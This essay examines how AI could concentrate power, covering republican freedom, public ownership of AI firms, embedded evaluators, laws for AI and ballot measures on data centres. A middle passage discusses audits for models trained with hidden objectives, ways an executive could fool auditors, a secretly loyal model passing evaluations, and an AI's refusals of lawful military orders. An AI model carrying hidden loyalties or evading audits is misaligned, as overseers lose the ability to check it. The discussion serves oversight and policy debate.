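Imagine three islands, each with a million residents. On each island, machines do all the work and one person owns the machines. On the first, the owner gives each resident $2,000 a year. On the second, each resident gets $100,000 a year, which the owner could stop at any time but never has. On the third, each resident gets $60,000 a year and has a legal right to it, which a court will enforce against the owner.

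Residents of the first island are poor. Those on the second are the richest, but they have reason to be careful. Suppose the owner plans to build a rocket launch site beside the main town. Nobody has forbidden objections, but a parent with two children on the allowance might keep quiet. The owner doesn't have to threaten anyone, and might sincerely believe everybody likes the plan. On the third island, residents can object freely and still get paid. Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies live somewhat like residents of the second island.

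The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the people on the second island are not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends the view that freedom means nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. The classic example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. Defining freedom as the absence of interference would make this slave free, which Pettit thinks is clearly wrong because the slave still depends on the master's mood and has to stay in favour. A generous owner could therefore end poverty without making anyone free in Pettit's sense.

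An obvious reply is that material welfare matters more. Almost everybody on the first island would move to the second if they could, and a parent whose child needs medicine doesn't much care whether it comes as a gift or a right. This reply is strong if the only alternative is poverty, but much weaker if the choice is between the second and third islands, since people on $60,000 a year are already comfortable.

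Even people who care only about money have a reason to prefer income they have a right to over a gift, because gifts can stop. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the second owner ends the allowance for good, perhaps because an heir takes over. The allowance would then have a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years. A resident's expected total over that period would be about $3.2 million, slightly more than the $3 million guaranteed on the third island. At a 3% chance a year, the expected total falls to $2.6 million. Most people would probably take the guaranteed income in either case, since losing the allowance would leave them with nothing.

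A kind owner could also be wrong about what is good for people. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A benevolent Roman might have fed everyone well and still kept slavery. When many people have a say, some may notice such mistakes and persuade the others.

For their right to an income to be secure, residents of the third island also need the power to make the owner pay, or someone independent of the owner who has it. If the owner's robots are the only police, the owner can ignore a court that rules for the residents. Alexander's moon would be no safer if property rights collapsed, as *On owning galaxies* suggests they might.

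Some proposals for sharing AI's gains are closer to the third island than charity is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of companies like OpenAI through a wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026). Citizens who legally owned the shares could sue over an unpaid dividend, which nobody can do over a broken pledge. But the fund's shares would need to carry votes to give the public any say in what the companies do.

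People might have some protection without a court if they could leave. In one of Alexander's scenarios, rich rulers of different colony worlds compete for settlers by offering better living conditions. English serfs gained from similar competition after the Black Death, when lords needed them to bring in the harvest. If an owner's machines did all the work, being able to leave would give residents leverage only if the owner wanted them for some other reason, such as company or admiration.

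## Whether and how to keep power spread

There is a serious case that AI would be safer in fewer hands. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead by testing a model for three months before release, whereas one with no competitors could test for a year. Limiting who has a dangerous tool also makes misuse less likely. If, to take invented figures, each organisation able to design a new virus with AI had a 0.1% chance of releasing one each year, the chance of a release in a year would be about 0.5% with five such organisations and 63% with a thousand. And if one country became too strong for anyone to challenge, great powers would stop fighting each other.

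80,000 Hours accepts that concentration could have these benefits, but argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could provide them too. The transition to concentrated power would also be dangerous. Developers competing for permanent control have more reason to skip tests than those competing for customers. A nuclear-armed country that expects to be helpless in two years might threaten to use its weapons while it still can. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

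The virus example also leaves out how long harm can last when nobody can stop it. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and lost power only because Vietnam invaded. A world ruler would face no outside country that could do the same. The case for concentration is therefore much stronger for a few specific tools than for power in general. Hardly anyone wants nuclear weapons to spread beyond the nine countries that have them, but this doesn't lead people to think that nine governments should own the world's factories.

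### Powers that check one another

Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of free societies, takes a middle position in *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026). The title comes from James Madison, who warned in 1788 that written limits alone, or "parchment barriers", would not restrain ambitious people. Ball argues that the American founders wanted several centres of power that would keep each other in check, rather than power scattered as widely as possible.

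Ball rejects both an AI future where any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others and one where a few companies control the economy. Ball argues that people should have broad access to AI, often anonymously, but that when an AI system does something that endangers bystanders, it should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Ball admits that these principles are in tension. For example, a company that keeps no record of its users can't trace a virus design back to one of them.

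Ball works for one of the companies that would need checking, although the essay gives only Ball's own views. A bigger problem is that Madison's balance depended on manpower. In the *Federalist*, Madison estimated that the national government could support an army of 30,000 at most, while the states could call on nearly half a million armed citizens. If a president's army needs hardly any soldiers, the states' advantage in numbers stops mattering, and the balance needs another physical basis. Several independent bodies could, for example, each control some of the machines that the government relies on.

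### Making technology spread

Buterin responds to premise 2 by proposing to use laws to make technology spread. In the example of the leader and the follower, this would raise the share of the gap that the follower closes each year. He suggests three ways to do it.

Common standards make it harder for a company to lock customers into its products. The European Union has required new phones to use the same charging socket since the end of 2024. Limits on non-compete agreements let employees take what they know to a rival. California has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872, which probably helped Silicon Valley's engineers spread their skills. The US government tried to ban them nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the government dropped its appeal in 2025.

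Buterin would also let newcomers connect their products to existing ones without the owner's permission. Someone could then build an AI assistant that imports all your records from a competitor's assistant, even if the competitor objects. This would weaken security, because thieves could use the same tools to extract your records. It would also require legal changes, because a 1998 American law forbids breaking most digital locks.

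These measures would work better on the products companies release than on what they keep secret, because a company can obey every standard and still keep its best model to itself. The non-compete rule will also lose its effect if AI takes over research, because an AI system can't resign and join a rival.

Wider access to strong models would address this more directly. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best models with everyone when that is safe and with several trusted bodies when it isn't, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. In June 2026 the Trump administration showed why other countries might want this. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate but switched off both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order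 covered close allies such as Britain, Canada and Japan (The News International, 2026, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*). The government lifted the order within weeks, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on July 1 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*).

A data centre in Frankfurt wouldn't have helped a German customer of Anthropic that month. Countries that want protection need both the machines and a model that nobody abroad can switch off, which for now mostly means an open-weight model several months behind the best. Matching one per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would take about 17,000 H100 chips, which would cost around $500 million at an assumed $30,000 each. A government can afford that, but few universities could.

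### Owning a share of the machines

The main remedy for premise 4 is to give people whose work has lost its value part ownership of what replaced them, so that they could still have some power. The most ambitious version comes from the Paris Manifesto, published in November 2026. In it, a group of prominent scholars demand international, "de-privatised" ownership of AI companies and more democracy inside companies generally, according to *Promi-Wissenschaftler schlagen Alarm gegen die Oligarchie*. In a milder version, a public fund holds shares and pays everyone a dividend.

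At today's prices the dividend would be tiny. Suppose the United States owned 10% of an AI company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November. Each of the country's 340 million people would have about $440 in shares, and a 4% payout would give each person about $18 a year. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, that would rise to about $1,800 a year. The public would therefore have to acquire its shares before the company's value soared, when it is still unclear which companies will succeed. Buying them at the market price would cost taxpayers $150 billion for one company, while confiscating them would deter investors.

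A stake that pays a dividend may bring little control. Because Anthropic's founders hold a special share with just over half of the votes, 10% of the ordinary shares would carry only about 5% of the votes. Whoever votes the public's shares also gains power. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it owns that stake itself and citizens receive no payments from it. For a fund that holds shares for the public to spread power, its trustees would have to be independent of both the president and the company.

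Alaska has come closest to a citizens' dividend. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the dividend depended on the yearly budget. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, and they elected a new one in 2018. A national fund for AI would need stronger legal protection, and so far it exists only in proposals like the one Altman discussed with Sanders.

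Vincent and colleagues would rather strengthen people's bargaining power directly, by having journalists, researchers and artists negotiate as groups over the information that AI companies use. An AI company that can learn from a thousand local newspapers hardly needs any one of them, so a newspaper that bargains alone gets almost nothing. If all thousand bargain together, the company has to reach a deal or do without them all. The newspapers could set a price and conditions on how the company uses their information. Governments would first have to make clear that such groups don't break competition law.

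AI companies could evade this by copying pages without asking or by training on another model's output. Acting together can work: in 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book. But the settlement was for downloading pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on books it had bought was legal. People also have this leverage only while AI needs new information from them.

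### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Premise 5 would be much weaker if machines could refuse to take part in a coup, as Berlin's civil servants refused to help Kapp. 80,000 Hours proposes training AI to follow the law and having outsiders test whether they can get it to help with a power grab.

If an army's machines could refuse illegal orders, they would also refuse some legal ones by mistake. Suppose they receive a million orders a year, of which ten are illegal. If they refuse 99% of the illegal orders and 0.1% of the legal ones, they will refuse about ten illegal orders and about 1,000 legal ones, some of them in battle. The Department of War made a similar complaint about Claude. The machines could instead pass doubtful orders to a human lawyer, but people might die during the delay.

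A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own. After that, a machine trained only to follow the law would have obeyed Hitler. Even in a working democracy, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal. The developers would have to decide in advance that the machines follow the court, and somebody would have to make sure the machines received the court's ruling. An army that holds a model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing illegal orders, so this safeguard needs rules that prevent any one official from altering the model.

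Audits are meant to catch hidden loyalties before a government installs a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to mislead them. A dishonest chief executive could give auditors false training data or a clean copy of the model. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files would reveal whether the government had installed the copy that was audited, but auditors would have to repeat the audit after every update.

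Courts and legislatures also need strong AI of their own. In Hadshar's Apex AI story, the council can't see what is happening because it relies on Apex's models for advice. A congress that used the president's AI to investigate the president would have the same problem. Public bodies have little money for this. The American government's centre for AI standards gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At list prices, the whole $10 million would pay for the AI that 17 typical OpenAI researchers use in a year.

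### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have made more progress on giving outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

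Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence and authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what it finds, while a bank can't choose its examiners and their agency can order it to change what it does.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Goodfire will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's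 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that one executive had a private version of the model, Apollo would have to find other proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its report.

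Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

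The companies are also under some outside pressure. Six of them, including Google and Meta, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

These assessments mostly concern AI that misbehaves rather than people who misuse it. Apollo's four questions are all about models that might work against their developer. A model that was secretly loyal to OpenAI's chief executive might pass every test, since it would be doing what its developer's leader wanted. To detect a power grab, evaluators would also have to ask who can change a model's instructions, who uses the unreleased models and what they use them for.

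### Measures that work against each other

Many of these measures restrain one powerful group by helping another. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The June order cut off customers around the world with one instruction from the executive, which shows how much power such oversight can bring. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Letting a president who thinks this way decide which models companies may release would check the companies without checking the president.

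Open release restrains both companies and presidents, because neither can recall a published model. But it also gives the model to criminals, who could already use GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox users cheaply. A software company can fix a browser in days, but making and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes months.

| Measure | Company leaders | Head of government | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
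| Licences from an agency the president controls | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Publishing model weights | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Evaluators who can publish | Weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Strong AI for courts and legislatures | Little change | Weaker | Little change, unless they steal it |
| Machines that refuse illegal orders | Weaker, if they can't retrain them | Weaker, if they can't retrain them | Little change |

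The last three rows look best because they give nobody new power to command others. They are also the easiest for a determined leader to cancel, by ending a contract, cutting a budget or ordering different machines. Licensing and open release would be harder to undo, but they need safeguards. For example, an agency could delay a release for 30 days but need a court's approval for anything longer. Developers could let hospitals and software companies use a new model for several months before publishing its weights. The lag between closed and open models already gives defenders a similar, unplanned head start.

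Campaigning against concentrated power could backfire. 80,000 Hours worries that it might give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone grabs power because they expect others to. It prefers work on audits and transparency to detailed public accounts of how to take over a country. In 2025 it advised most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly. Caution about publicity makes more sense for takeover plans than for the measures in the table, which legislators can't adopt without a public debate.

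### What voters can still stop

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported campaigners' estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

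Many of the ballot measures limit data centres to 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what a one-gigawatt AI site would need. In Sunbury, Ohio, such a limit threatened a $2 billion Amazon project. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). These measures are good evidence that ordinary people still have leverage when companies need something the public controls, in this case permission to build.

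But the votes may not slow the industry much. Some of the measures last only 180 days, and several in Illinois were advisory, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026). State laws often protect projects already approved. Before the election, an industry analyst told Reuters that developers would probably move their projects elsewhere. US data centre capacity under construction grew by 48% in the first half of the year, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026).

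Wider bans are harder to pass. Maine's legislature voted in April to stop issuing permits for large data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, as Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reported.

The limits on new data centres could even help the largest companies. National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Higher rents, like the long leases, would raise newcomers' fixed costs and favour companies that already have sites. A town would do more to spread power if it used its veto to bargain, for example by demanding a share of the profits or computing time for a local university.

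National and international efforts have produced less so far. On November 21, the first Paris Summit Against International Oligarchy promoted the manifesto, which the economist Gabriel Zucman started. The manifesto's signatories include Piketty, Krugman, Acemoglu and Pettit, according to Bianet's *Aşırı servetin siyasi gücüne karşı uluslararası dayanışma çağrısı* (2026). They want to change who owns AI companies, set a minimum tax on the very rich and strengthen protection for independent media.

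Brecha's *Manifiesto contra la oligarquía internacional* (2026) says that the richest 0.0001% of people owned wealth equal to 3% of world output in 1987 and 17% in 2026. Their wealth therefore grew about 4.5% a year faster than output. A signatory writing in IPS Journal suggests taxing billionaires' wealth at 2% a year, which would offset less than half of that gap. The signatory adds that forcing governments to act will take far greater popular mobilisation. The summit shows that eminent scholars are worried, but they have nothing to withhold as leverage, unlike the voters of Sunbury.

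On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It has four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public.

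Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, but control by any human would satisfy this, including a dictator with an obedient robot army. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, though the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers don't face competitive elections. Disclosure and independent checks would do more to prevent concentrated power, particularly if the experts reported to legislatures and the public as well as to ministers.

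Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the United States, where most leading developers are based, may not sign. Even if it does, the summit is not until November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). If AI agents keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, they will be far more capable by then.
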